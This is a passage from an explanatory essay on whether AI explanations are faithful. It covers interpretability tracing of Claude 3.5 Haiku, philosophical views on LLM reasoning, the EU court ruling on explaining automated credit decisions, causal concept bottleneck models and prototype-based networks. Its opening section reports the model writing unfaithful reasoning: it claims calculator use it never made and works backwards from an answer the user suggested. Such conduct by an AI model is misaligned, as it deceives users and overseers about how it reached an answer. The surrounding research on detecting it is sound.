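The reply about carrying came after the answer, so it cannot have helped to produce it. Many models now write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Such text can be part of the cause, because the model takes in what it has already written before it chooses the next word. The same researchers traced three examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

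| Problem | What the model wrote | What the tracing found |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | A calculation that uses the square root of 64 | The model did compute the square root of 64 |
| The cosine of 23,423 | That it had used a calculator, which it did not have | No sign of any calculation |
| The same cosine, to be multiplied by 5, after the user suggested a final answer of 4 | A cosine of 0.8 | The model divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8 |

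In the last example, the model derived the cosine of 0.8 from the answer, 4, although its explanation starts with the cosine and multiplies it by 5 to get 4, and each line seems to follow from the one before. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8.

Another test varied the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the written reasoning ended at whatever answer the user had proposed. On the square root problem, the model kept computing that the root of 64 is 8 and always reached the correct result, with some second-guessing. If a calculation arrives at any answer the user proposes, the proposal helped produce that calculation. Outsiders can run this test because it does not require access to the model's activations.

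The researchers describe their example as somewhat artificial, and three hand-picked cases cannot show how often written reasoning is faithful. But the cases show that one model can write both faithful and unfaithful reasoning, and that readers may not be able to tell which is which from the text alone.

### Is the text itself reasoning?

Philosophers disagree about whether a chain of thought is reasoning at all. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) say that it only looks like reasoning. They compare it with abduction, as when someone finds a wet lawn and infers that it probably rained. A language model can produce such a hypothesis because its training text contains many of them. But they argue that it selects words by their learned probabilities and does not check the hypothesis against the world. On this view, a model asked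 to think step by step imitates the way people set out their reasoning, a format that tends to accompany correct solutions.

Kempt and Lavie (2026) reply in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that imitating the process can be a way of carrying it out. Newer models train on problems whose solutions a program can check, and they use their own text to try out approaches, find mistakes and start again. Kempt and Lavie also cite a proof that transformers can solve more kinds of problem when they write intermediate steps than when they answer at once. They accept that this reasoning is brittle and lacks people's grounding in experience.

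Floridi and colleagues and Kempt and Lavie partly disagree about what "reasoning" should mean. Floridi and colleagues want a reasoner to test its hypotheses against reality, whereas Kempt and Lavie require only that the steps solve the problem. The evidence favours Kempt and Lavie on the narrower question of whether a model only continues text with likely words. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers replaced those features with the ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". Choosing a probable word can evidently involve an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

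Neither view settles whether the written text is faithful. Someone who works backwards from a suggested answer is also reasoning, but their written calculation misrepresents how they reached the answer.

### The legal right to "the logic involved"

In the European Union, faithfulness is also a legal matter. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

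In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that phrase requires. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK's credit standing too low. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also supplied a score that showed very good credit, so the explanation did not even agree with the decision.

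An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the agency supplied nothing further and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. When CK challenged that refusal, the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can tell that the decision was really based on it.

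The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that people are entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The agency therefore has to explain how it reached the result that led to the refusal and, if that result differed from the score it gave CK, why the two differed. Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, but handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet the duty either, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access in such cases.

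The Court notes that the word "logic" can cover "a wide range of 'logics'", and that the Czech and Polish versions of the regulation use words meaning "procedure" and "principles". Both a weighted sum and a list of rules would qualify, so the word does not commit the Court to any view of what happens inside a model.

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, but the Court also suggested a way to satisfy them that may require less. For credit profiling, it said, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation without examining how its model calculates anything. The explanation could be true and useful, but CK could not learn from it whether the agency had given the data equal weight. To find that out, someone would have to examine how the agency calculated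 the score.

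## Models built around a causal graph

An ordinary concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts and then decides from all of them at once. No concept affects another, so correcting one leaves the predictions for the rest unchanged, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out. If a radiologist marks the joint space as narrow in the knee model, its prediction about bone spurs stays the same. Some researchers instead arrange the concepts in a causal graph, with arrows from some concepts to others and finally to the decision. A user can then explain a decision by following the arrows that lead to it.

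### Right about the model or right about the world

A model has causal transparency if its users can see which of its internal variables cause its decision, and so can work out what the model would decide if one of them changed. It has causal reliability if the causal structure it uses matches that of the world.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is transparent but unreliable. The model classifies a pictured coloured digit as even or odd. Its concepts are the number and the colour, and both have arrows to the decision. Anyone can see from the graph that colour affects the answer, but colour has nothing to do with whether a number is even. The readable pneumonia models were also transparent but unreliable, since physicians could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk and could tell that this was wrong.

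A model might also follow the true causes without anyone being able to see how. According to *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* (2025), researchers have mostly treated opacity and reliability as separate problems, studying the first in explainable AI and the second in causal machine learning. An applicant who is refused a loan may need both transparency and reliability. Transparency is enough to find out why the model refused the loan, but advice on how to become less of a risk also has to be right about what causes that risk.

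### Neural causal models

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, define a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which every equation is a small neural network. Each network calculates one variable from its causes and from random numbers between 0 and 1, which serve as the background variables. If something outside the model affects two variables, their networks share a random number.

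Xia and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model whose variables have finitely many values and whose arrows form no loops, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three of Pearl's levels. But the causal hierarchy theorem applies to neural networks too, so training on observational data may produce a model that is wrong about interventions.

Designers can narrow the choice by supplying a graph, so that each network receives only the variables with arrows into the variable it computes. This settles some causal questions but not others. To test whether a question is settled, Xia and colleagues train two models on the same data and graph. Both must fit the data, but one makes the answer as low as possible and the other makes it as high as possible. If the two answers agree, the data and graph settle the question; otherwise, the method reports failure. With unlimited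 data and perfect training, this test is always right. In practice, the researchers count the answers as agreeing if the gap between them is small, such as 0.01 or 0.05.

In the invented pneumonia records, 900 of the 1,000 patients with asthma got intensive care and 45 of them died, while 100 got ordinary care and 5 of them died. We want to know what the death rate would have been if all 1,000 had got ordinary care. Suppose the graph has an arrow from care to death and allows for a hidden cause of both, such as severity. The data do not show how the 900 would have fared under ordinary care. In one model they would all have lived, which gives a death rate of 0.5 per cent, and in another they would all have died, which gives 90.5 per cent. Both models fit the graph and the data, so the method correctly reports failure.

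If the graph omits the hidden cause, both models give an answer of 5 per cent, although the correct answer is 32 per cent where intensive care saves lives. The test shows whether a graph and the data are enough to answer a question, but it assumes the graph is correct.

### Causal concept graph models

Neural causal models need data that somebody has already recorded as variables, such as asthma and care. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, start from raw inputs such as photographs, and they aim only at transparency. Their model decides in three steps:

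1. A network reads the input and produces two lists of numbers for each concept, one for use if the concept holds and one for use if it does not.
2. The model predicts the concepts that have no arrows into them directly from the input.
3. It predicts every other concept from its parents, which are the concepts with arrows into it. Each parent passes on a mixture of its two lists, weighted by how probable the concept is. The decision is the last concept in the chain.

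The graph can come from an expert, from an algorithm that searches the data for causes, or from training. A model that learns its graph in training starts with a possible arrow in each direction between every pair of concepts. Training adjusts the arrows' strengths together with the model's other weights, drops weak arrows and penalises loops. If a loop remains, the method deletes its weakest arrow. During training, each concept receives the true values of its parents instead of the predicted ones, which prepares the model for users who overwrite its concepts.

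Users can intervene by correcting a wrong prediction or by setting a concept to any value. When they set a value, the model deletes the arrows into that concept, recalculates everything downstream and leaves everything upstream unchanged.

### A what-if question on four concepts

The simplest of the datasets, called Checkmark, has four yes-or-no concepts. Concept c is always the opposite of b, and the decision d is "yes" if a and c both hold. The trained model found this graph, with arrows from b to c, from c to d and from a to d. Take an input for which a and b are both "yes":

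| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | yes | yes | no | no |
| Set b to "no" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Set c to "yes" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Set c to "no" and b to "no" | yes | no | no | no |

To find out what the model would have decided if b had been "no", the user sets b to "no", keeps everything else that the model took from this input, and reruns the later steps. Concept c becomes "yes", and so does the decision. In an ordinary bottleneck model that had learned to decide from a and c, changing b would leave c at "no", so the decision would not change.

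The third row shows the difference between observing a value and setting it. Anyone who saw that c was "yes" could infer that b was "no", but setting c to "yes" leaves b as it was. In the last row, c is fixed, so b no longer affects the decision. Dominici and colleagues call this blocking and suggest using it to stop a sensitive attribute from influencing a result.

The graph lowers accuracy only slightly. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with facial attributes, the model with a learned graph predicted 78.2 per cent of all labels correctly, compared with 79.0 per cent for an ordinary bottleneck model and 79.6 per cent for an unrestricted network. On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the same three models scored 93.3, 92.2 and 94.9 per cent, respectively.

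Dominici and colleagues then disturbed the inputs to make the models err more often, and corrected some of the concepts. On CelebA, seven corrections raised the graph model's accuracy on the remaining labels by about 15 percentage points. The other models needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain. Blocking removed the whole effect of one concept on another in the graph models and almost none of it in the ordinary ones. The result for the graph models follows from their design, because a concept's value can reach another concept only along the arrows.

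On a fourth dataset, a model that learned its own graph got 99.4 per cent of the labels right, but its rules can give the wrong answer when a user asks what would happen if an object were different. The researchers arranged pictures of squares and hearts so that hearts on the right are large, hearts at the top are red, and the correct decision is "yes" for objects that are both large and red. A causal discovery algorithm recovered this structure. The model instead predicted shape from size, colour from shape, and the decision from size and colour. Suppose a user takes a small blue square and asks what would happen if it were large. By the model's rules, the square becomes a heart, the heart becomes red, and the decision becomes "yes", although the correct decision for a large blue square is "no".

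Dominici and colleagues reply that their aim is to show how a model reasons, and that its reasoning doesn't have to match the world. They accept that two training runs on the same data can produce different graphs. Because the graphs are visible, users can compare the models and choose, for example, one that does not predict income from gender. They add that a good model may have to depart from the world if the world is biased. This reply is reasonable for an auditor, but it won't help someone who wants to act on the model's what-if answers.

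### Causally reliable bottleneck models

De Felice and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Dominici's, want the graph to match the world as well. An expert can supply it, but they also offer an automatic method:

1. A language model suggests concepts, and a second model, which matches images with text, labels the data. The researchers needed this step only for a set of chest x-rays that came without concept labels.
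2. A discovery algorithm looks for the graph that best fits the labels. It adds links as long as the fit improves, then removes links as long as that improves it further. Where the data fit an arrow in either direction, it leaves the link undirected.
3. A language model judges each undirected link, with the help of retrieved web pages or papers. It chooses whether the first concept affects the second, the second affects the first, or neither. The method asks ten times and takes the most common answer.
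4. In the finished model, each concept is a weighted sum of its parents. A separate network sets the weights afresh for every input.

A user's correction spreads along the arrows, as in Dominici and colleagues' models. The accuracy of the final decision was again close to that of an unrestricted network:

| Data | Unrestricted network | Ordinary bottleneck (weighted sum) | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
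| Celebrity photographs | 75.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Bird photographs | 60.3% | 56.8% | 58.1% |
| Chest x-rays | 80.0% | 76.6% | 80.5% |
| Lung disease, all concepts | 71.0% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Lung disease, smoking as the only concept | 71.0% | 56.0% | 70.8% |

One experiment tested whether a better graph protects a model from a misleading pattern. All the odd digits were green in the training pictures, but all the even digits were green in the test pictures. The discovery algorithm linked colour to evenness, and the language model correctly removed the link. The causal model still failed on the test pictures, as the others did, because the part that reads the image had also learned the colour pattern. The graph helped only when the researchers supplied the true number. The causal model then got about 90 per cent right, the largest improvement of any model.

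### Whether the graph is right

If smokers have bronchitis more often, the data fit an arrow in either direction between smoking and bronchitis. With three or more concepts, the direction can sometimes be inferred from the data. For example, two unrelated causes of the same illness become associated among people who have it. But a chain of arrows and the same chain reversed produce the same pattern of associations. The discovery algorithms that De Felice and colleagues consider also assume that the recorded concepts include the relevant common causes, which was not true of the pneumonia records. De Felice and colleagues leave hidden causes to future work.

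To measure the errors, they drew 10,000 cases from each of five networks whose true graphs are known. The table gives the number of wrong links:

| Network (true arrows) | Ordinary bottleneck | Discovery algorithm | Algorithm and language model | Language model alone | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease (8) | 11 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 9 |
| Proteins in cells (17) | 23 | 17 | 7 | 20 | 18 |
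| Car insurance (52) | 74 | 19 | 18 | 351 | 117 |
| Patient monitoring (46) | 78 | 13 | 10 | 543 | 222 |
| Hail forecasting (66) | 117 | 22 | 22 | 107 | 513 |

The language model alone did worse than random guessing on four of the five networks, but it was much more useful for finishing the algorithm's work. On the protein network, the scores imply that the algorithm found all 17 links but none of their directions, and that the language model then got ten of the directions right. But the documents supplied for that network included the research paper the network came from. Without retrieved documents, the combined method made 12 errors instead of 7. The test therefore shows that a language model can look up a known graph, which is easier than working out an unknown one.

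Stronger language models help in some cases. In a later comparison on the protein network, errors fell from 8.5 on average with GPT-4o to 3 with GPT-5. On the hail network, 21.5 errors remained with every model tested. The language model is used only on links that the algorithm leaves undirected, so it cannot add a missing link or reverse a wrong arrow.

De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that biased data or documents can make the graph less reliable. They argue that the graph is still much closer to the truth than the flat graph of an ordinary bottleneck model, even when the algorithm has only 100 cases to work with, and that a wrong graph does little harm to the model's decisions.

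### What the arrows leave out

To support that last reply, the researchers reversed, added or deleted a growing share of the graph's arrows. Even when they altered every arrow, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points. They count this as robustness, but it also means that high accuracy is no evidence that the graph is correct. They also proved that their model can approximate any function from inputs to decisions, whatever its graph, so the graph hardly restricts what the model can decide.

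Adjustable weights allow a model to make correct decisions while its explanations omit a factor that affected them. Suppose the only arrow to the decision in a lender's graph comes from income. Among applicants with an income but no clean record, the lender approves those with a guarantor. The network that sets the weight on income reads the whole application, so it can make the weight positive for applicants with a guarantor and negative for the others. The model then decides every case in this group correctly, but its explanations cite only income.

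The last row of the accuracy table suggests that something similar happens in practice. With smoking as the only concept, the ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy fell to 56.0 per cent, while the causal model's stayed at 70.8. A single yes-or-no fact about smoking cannot explain the difference, so the causal model must have used other information from the input.

An arrow in the causal graph can be correct and still have a puzzling weight. In De Felice and colleagues' sample explanation, the model rates lung cancer as almost certain but predicts that the patient is not short of breath. The stated reason is a strong negative weight on "tuberculosis or lung cancer", although both diseases cause breathlessness. The researchers say that they do not claim to recover the true equations.

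Dominici and colleagues' models have a similar gap, because a parent passes on a list of numbers from the input as well as its "yes" or "no". They derived rules such as "d if a and c" by tabulating the model's most common prediction for each combination of parents, and they warn that other information in the input may change individual predictions. The rules describe the model's usual behaviour, but the model may not follow them to reach its predictions.

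Both kinds of model compute their outputs by following the causal graph. They have a state for each concept, and changing that state can affect only what lies downstream in the graph. The designers decide in advance which state stands for which concept, so nobody has to search for a mapping. Training must still give the states the right meaning. A post-hoc graph offers less than this. *DiConStruct* (2024), for example, trains a surrogate to imitate a black box and draws a causal graph of the concepts behind its scores. That graph describes the surrogate, and the black box may work differently.

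A missing path in a built-in graph therefore guarantees that one concept's value did not affect another, while an arrow shows only that it could have. The guarantee applies only to the concept's value, not to everything in the input related to that concept. In a mock hiring task, De Felice and colleagues fixed the concept "qualified", which reduced the effect of "attractive" on the hiring decision to zero. But the weights on the remaining arrows still depended on the photograph, so the applicant's looks could have influenced the decision without passing through either concept.

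Researchers can check how much a model relies on its concepts by changing them. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less when somebody corrects or corrupts them. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) suggests measuring the effect of every concept in a graph like Dominici and colleagues'. Designers could also prevent this bypass by fixing the weights and passing on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. The model would then have to decide from its named concepts and would lose accuracy wherever they left out something that mattered.

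## Deciding by similar past cases

Case-based reasoning does not require finding out what causes what, as deciding with a causal graph does. The system stores past cases with known outcomes and decides a new case by its similarity to them, so an explanation can list the cases it used and the weight it gave each one. That explanation is faithful only if the system actually used those cases. It will also mislead people if the system's measure of similarity differs from theirs.

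### The value of an action

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) turned this idea into a formula, in a theory of how people decide under uncertainty. Their book, *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, recommends the theory for situations in which people can't list the possible states of the world or give them probabilities. A case consists of a past problem q, the action a that somebody took, and the result r. For a new problem p, the value of an action is

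U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r)

The sum covers the past cases in which somebody took action a. The similarity s(p, q) is zero or more, and u(r) measures how good the result was. Results above the decision maker's aspiration level count as positive and results below it as negative. An action that nobody has tried gets a value of 0.

Suppose a lender has only three past loans to go by, and no rule. A new applicant has a steady income but neither a clean record nor a guarantor. The lender measures the similarity between two people by the share of these three facts that match. Each loan's result is its profit relative to what the lender considers acceptable, in hundreds of euros.

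| Past borrower | Result | Similarity | Contribution | Similarity if income counts double | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, clean record, no guarantor | +3 | 2/3 | +2 | 3/4 | +2.25 |
| Income, no clean record, guarantor | +3 | 2/3 | +2 | 3/4 | +2.25 |
| No income, no clean record, no guarantor | −8 | 2/3 | −5.33 | 1/2 | −4 |
| Total for approving | | | −1.33 | | +0.5 |

Refusing has no past cases, so its value is 0. The lender therefore refuses the loan if all three facts count equally and approves it if income counts double. If the lender decides by this calculation, the table is a faithful explanation of the decision, because every number in it is used to reach that decision. But the three cases don't determine how much income should count.

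Gilboa and Schmeidler did not think the formula suited every decision. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (1997), they point out that it would make a house buyer value every unfamiliar house at 0, even one in a neighbourhood where the buyer used to live. Their revised formula compares problem-action pairs, since driving on the left in New York is much the same mistake as driving on the right in London. They also concede that adding up the evidence from past cases is sometimes unreasonable.

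### Arguing from precedent

Lawyers in common-law countries routinely argue from past cases, and programs have imitated them for decades. The best known is HYPO, which Kevin Ashley built for US trade secret law. It describes cases by factors, which *JusticeBot* (2023), quoting Ashley, defines as common collections of facts that strengthen or weaken a plaintiff's claim.

HYPO constructs arguments for both sides. One side cites a precedent it wants the court to follow. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) describes how the opponent can reply. If the plaintiff cites a case that an earlier plaintiff won, the defendant can point to a factor that helped the earlier plaintiff but is missing now, or to one that helps the defendant now but was missing then. The defendant can also cite a counterexample, a similar case that an earlier defendant won.

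A precedent sometimes settles a new case. Suppose a company sued a former employee and won because the employee had signed a confidentiality agreement, even though the company had shown its secret to a few outsiders. In a new case, the employee also signed an agreement, but the company told no outsiders. The second company has the same factor in its favour and one fewer against it, so its case is stronger. The philosopher John Horty developed such arguments into a theory of precedential constraint. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains that this theory concerns how a court must decide a new case to keep the case law consistent. The argument requires only a list of factors and the side each one favours, not a similarity score. If the new case had a factor against the company that the earlier case lacked, the precedent would no longer settle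 it.

In law, a cited case is part of the justification for a ruling because precedent gives the court a reason to rule the same way, whereas past loans are only evidence about whether a new borrower will repay. This makes it easy to confuse a good justification with a faithful explanation. A neural network trained on past rulings might produce rulings consistent with every such argument without retrieving any cases. Citing the precedent would then justify the network's ruling but would not describe how the network reached it. HYPO avoids this problem because it produces arguments and leaves the ruling to others.

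### Comparing patches of photographs

A photograph does not come with a list of factors. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, learns what to compare. It identifies bird species by comparing parts of a new photograph with stored parts of old ones, called prototypes:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of numbers that describes one patch of the picture.
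2. The model compares every cell with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 species, and measures the squared distance d² between the two lists of numbers.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
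5. For each species, it calculates a weighted sum of these scores. The species' own prototypes have weights of around 1 and most others have weights near 0. The species with the highest total wins.

Training pulls patches towards the prototypes of their own species and away from those of other species. It also replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of that species, so users can look at it. In one example, the model matched a bird's head to the head of a red-bellied woodpecker with a score of 6.499 and its wing to a woodpecker's wing with a score of 4.392. It combined these and other match scores to identify the bird correctly. Depending on the image network, ProtoPNet was between 3.5 percentage points less accurate and 2.9 points more accurate than the same network without prototypes.

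Chen and colleagues stress that the model actually uses these explanations to classify the bird. It does use the scores, since changing one changes the total. But "this looks like that" also implies that a high score corresponds to what a person would mean by "looks like".

### What the network treats as similar

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* and found that it can fail in both directions. In the first experiment, they picked a prototype of a bird's head that the model had correctly matched to the head in a new photograph. They then changed the photograph's colour values by at most 8 on a scale of 255. People could not see the difference, but the model now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before. It still named the right species.

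Deliberate tampering of this kind is rare, but the conditions in the second experiment could arise by accident, for example if a hospital or museum combined pictures from two sources. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. The trained model gave high similarity scores to compressed test photographs of those species and much lower scores to the uncompressed originals, although people can barely tell the two apart. The model had evidently learned to use traces of the compression, which a user who saw two matching heads would not discover.

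*HIVE* (2021) asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were. Their ratings barely correlated (0.06) with the scores of ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its comparisons in a decision tree, and had no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's scores.

A separate problem is that the model shows users only its best matches. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate this with two imaginary photographs of penguins:

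| Prototype | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin | Score in photograph 1 | Score in photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The best match in both photographs is the royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. But the first photograph gets 115 points for royal and 47 for emperor, while the second gets 115 for royal and 137 for emperor. "Because it has a royal penguin's beak" therefore fits both photographs and isn't enough to explain either decision. Soria and colleagues calculated how many of the top matches a user would need to see for those matches to guarantee the model's decision. For bird photographs the average was 239, while such models typically show ten.

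### Attempts to repair prototype models

Researchers have worked on both problems. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered photographs made ProtoPNet's matches more stable but reduced its accuracy. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2020) adds a second explanation that estimates how much properties such as colour and texture contributed to a similarity score. This could reveal a match that depends on something people would not notice, but the added explanation is post-hoc and may not reflect how the model computed the score.

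*This Looks Like Those* (2023) shows several example patches for each prototype, so that users can see what the patches have in common. In a user study, people who saw these explanations scored 62.1 per cent on average. Those who saw ProtoPNet's scored 51.5 per cent, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Changing the final sum can shorten the list of matches. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on bird photographs. ProtoPNet needed 314 matches on average to guarantee a decision, whereas PIP-Net, a later model, needed 18 and was almost as accurate (82.7 per cent against 83.9). PIP-Net has no negative weights and sets most of its weights to zero, so fewer prototypes can affect the result. It still needed 30 matches for pets and 103 for flowers.

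*Engram Memory Network* (2026), one of the newest designs, retrieves prototypes that are closer to the new picture than those of earlier models. The researchers trained it on broad categories, then checked whether its best-matching prototype came from the same hidden subcategory as the picture. It did in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 19.5 per cent for the best earlier model and 1 per cent by chance. It also improved on that model by an average of 17 per cent on two automatic measures of visual similarity. Those measures only approximate human judgement, and the researchers did not ask people to judge the similarity themselves.

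### Looking for cases in an ordinary network

ProtoPNet is designed to store patches, but an ordinary network keeps only its weights after training. In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a network's decisions can still be traced to individual training cases.

Their method uses the activations of the last hidden layer, φ(x), for an input x. For each action, they fit a weighted sum of these activations to the returns that the action had in the training cases. The best weights depend on those returns, so the fitted score can be rewritten as a sum over cases:

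Q(x, a) = Σ αᵢ(x) · rᵢ(a), with αᵢ(x) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(x)

Here rᵢ(a) is the return of action a in case i, and the matrix G records how the neurons' activations go together across the training cases. The case coefficient αᵢ(x) replaces similarity and is the same for every action. Gilboa and Schmeidler's cases record only the action somebody took, but this method needs a return for every action in every case. Yan and colleagues constructed these returns for their experiments.

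To apply the method to the three past loans, suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, with activations of (1, 0) for the first borrower, (1, 1) for the second, (0, 1) for the third and (1, 0) for the new applicant. The coefficients for the three past borrowers are then 2/3, 1/3 and −1/3. The score for approving is 2 + 1 + 2.67, or 5.67. The third borrower's loss of 8 counts in favour of approval because its coefficient is negative.

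In Gilboa and Schmeidler's original theory, a past failure can count against an action or be irrelevant, but it can't count in the action's favour. Yan and colleagues therefore accept the coefficients as measures of a case's relevance only if none is negative. If any are negative, the sum is still correct, but it does not describe a case-based decision in the theory's sense.

A separate theorem states when the fitted scores must lead to the same decision as the network's own. Suppose the two sets of scores differ by at most ε for every action. The network's score can then be at most ε lower for the action with the highest fitted score and at most ε higher for a rival, so that action's lead can shrink by at most 2ε. If its lead in the fitted scores is more than 2ε, the network must choose it too.

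One of the tasks was bidding in an electricity market, with real data on demand and an artificial market price. For one input, the fitted scores for a low, medium and high bid were 14.06, 6.07 and −2.60, while the network's were 13.91, 7.35 and −2.36. The largest difference is 1.29 and the low bid's lead is 7.99, so the theorem guarantees that both choose the low bid. The other two tasks used census and credit card records:

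| Task | Fitted scores and network choose the same action | Theorem guarantees it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bidding | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| Loan approval, from census records | 98.3% | 91.9% |
| Credit card limits | 95.3% | 79.9% |

This agreement is weak evidence, because the network's own last step is also a weighted sum of the same activations, trained to predict the same returns. A second fit should therefore give nearly the same scores. The existence of a decomposition also shows nothing about what the network learned, since every set of activations has one, including those of an untrained network, as Yan and colleagues note. Training makes the fitted scores match the trained network's scores much better, but it does not create the division into cases.

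The coefficients also failed the test for a case-based interpretation. Yan and colleagues examined 250 bidding inputs and found negative coefficients for every one, averaging 44 per cent of the total. Setting them to zero might leave the decisions unchanged, but the researchers' upper bound on the resulting error was typically 54 times the winning margin, which is too loose to show whether it would. Negative coefficients appeared for every input even in an artificial task whose correct answers came from a case-based rule.

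Yan and colleagues also built an explicit case-based model for the bidding task. It finds the 50 most similar training cases and adds up their returns using non-negative weights. This model and the network chose the same bid for 95.9 per cent of inputs, but their scores for the high bid had a correlation of only 0.112. The model's 50 cases can therefore usually predict the network's bid, but the network does not calculate its scores the way the model does.

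A short list of cases from the decomposition can mislead too. For the low bid above, the researchers list three supporting and three opposing cases, which together contribute −0.70 and so favour the medium bid. The more than 13,000 other cases contribute 8.70 and determine the choice. In the artificial task, removing the ten strongest supporting cases and refitting the scores barely reduced the winning margin, and the researchers could not show that this reduced it more than removing ten cases at random.

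So the network's output matches a sum over training cases, but there is no evidence that the network computes that sum. It has no internal state for each training case, and the researchers calculate the coefficients outside it. The training cases shaped its weights, but the coefficients do not show what the network would have decided without a particular case. Finding that out would require retraining the network without that case.

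### Who decides what is similar?

The main objection to case-based explanations is that they don't explain what makes cases similar. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that any two cases are alike and unlike in infinitely many ways, and that the difficulty is working out which ones matter. ProtoPNet learns which ones matter through training, which produces a network that people can't read. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) warns that ProtoPNet's prototypes may capture recurring visual patterns instead of human concepts.

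Economists can measure similarity without explaining it. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) prove that if a person's choices are consistent enough, an observer can derive both the similarity of cases and the value of results from those choices. With the three loans, the observer could ask what the lender would do if the third borrower had caused a smaller or larger loss. A lender who counts all three facts equally is undecided at a loss of 6, while one who counts income double is undecided at 9. If the observer knows that the first two borrowers count equally and the lender is undecided at 9, the observer can infer that the third borrower is two-thirds as similar to the applicant as each of the first two.

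This makes similarity testable, but the result only summarizes the lender's choices. It does not show why income counts double or whether it should. A lender with some other method might make the same choices, so the summary describes how the lender decides only if the lender really weighs cases.

Another reply is that people judge by similarity too, often without being able to say what the similarity consists of. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues that prototypes suit human thinking better than lists of numerical weights do. Physicians, for example, compare patients with mental pictures of typical diseases. This is a good reason to expect people to find explanations based on prototypes easy to follow, but that isn't enough. In the JPEG experiment, the matching heads were easy to follow but left out the compression that affected the score.

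Legal reasoning programs such as HYPO handle this better because their factors have names. An opponent can object that a factor is missing or that the two cases differ in a way that matters, and the objection concerns something the program actually uses. However, somebody has to choose the factors and find them in each case. A list of factors can also leave out who did what to whom, and capturing that would require comparing relations.

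## Analogy as a match between relations

Suppose a program describes a lawsuit by three factors: a bank, a borrower and a claim for damages. The description is the same whether the bank sued the borrower or the borrower sued the bank. To tell these cases apart, the program needs relations, which hold between things, as well as attributes, which belong to one thing. An analogy compares the relations in one case with those in another.

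The psychologist Dedre Gentner set out the standard theory of analogy in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She argues that people interpret an analogy by pairing each object in a familiar situation, the base, with an object in a new one, the target. They discard the objects' attributes and try to carry over the relations between the objects. When someone hears that an atom is like the solar system, they pair the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. They infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

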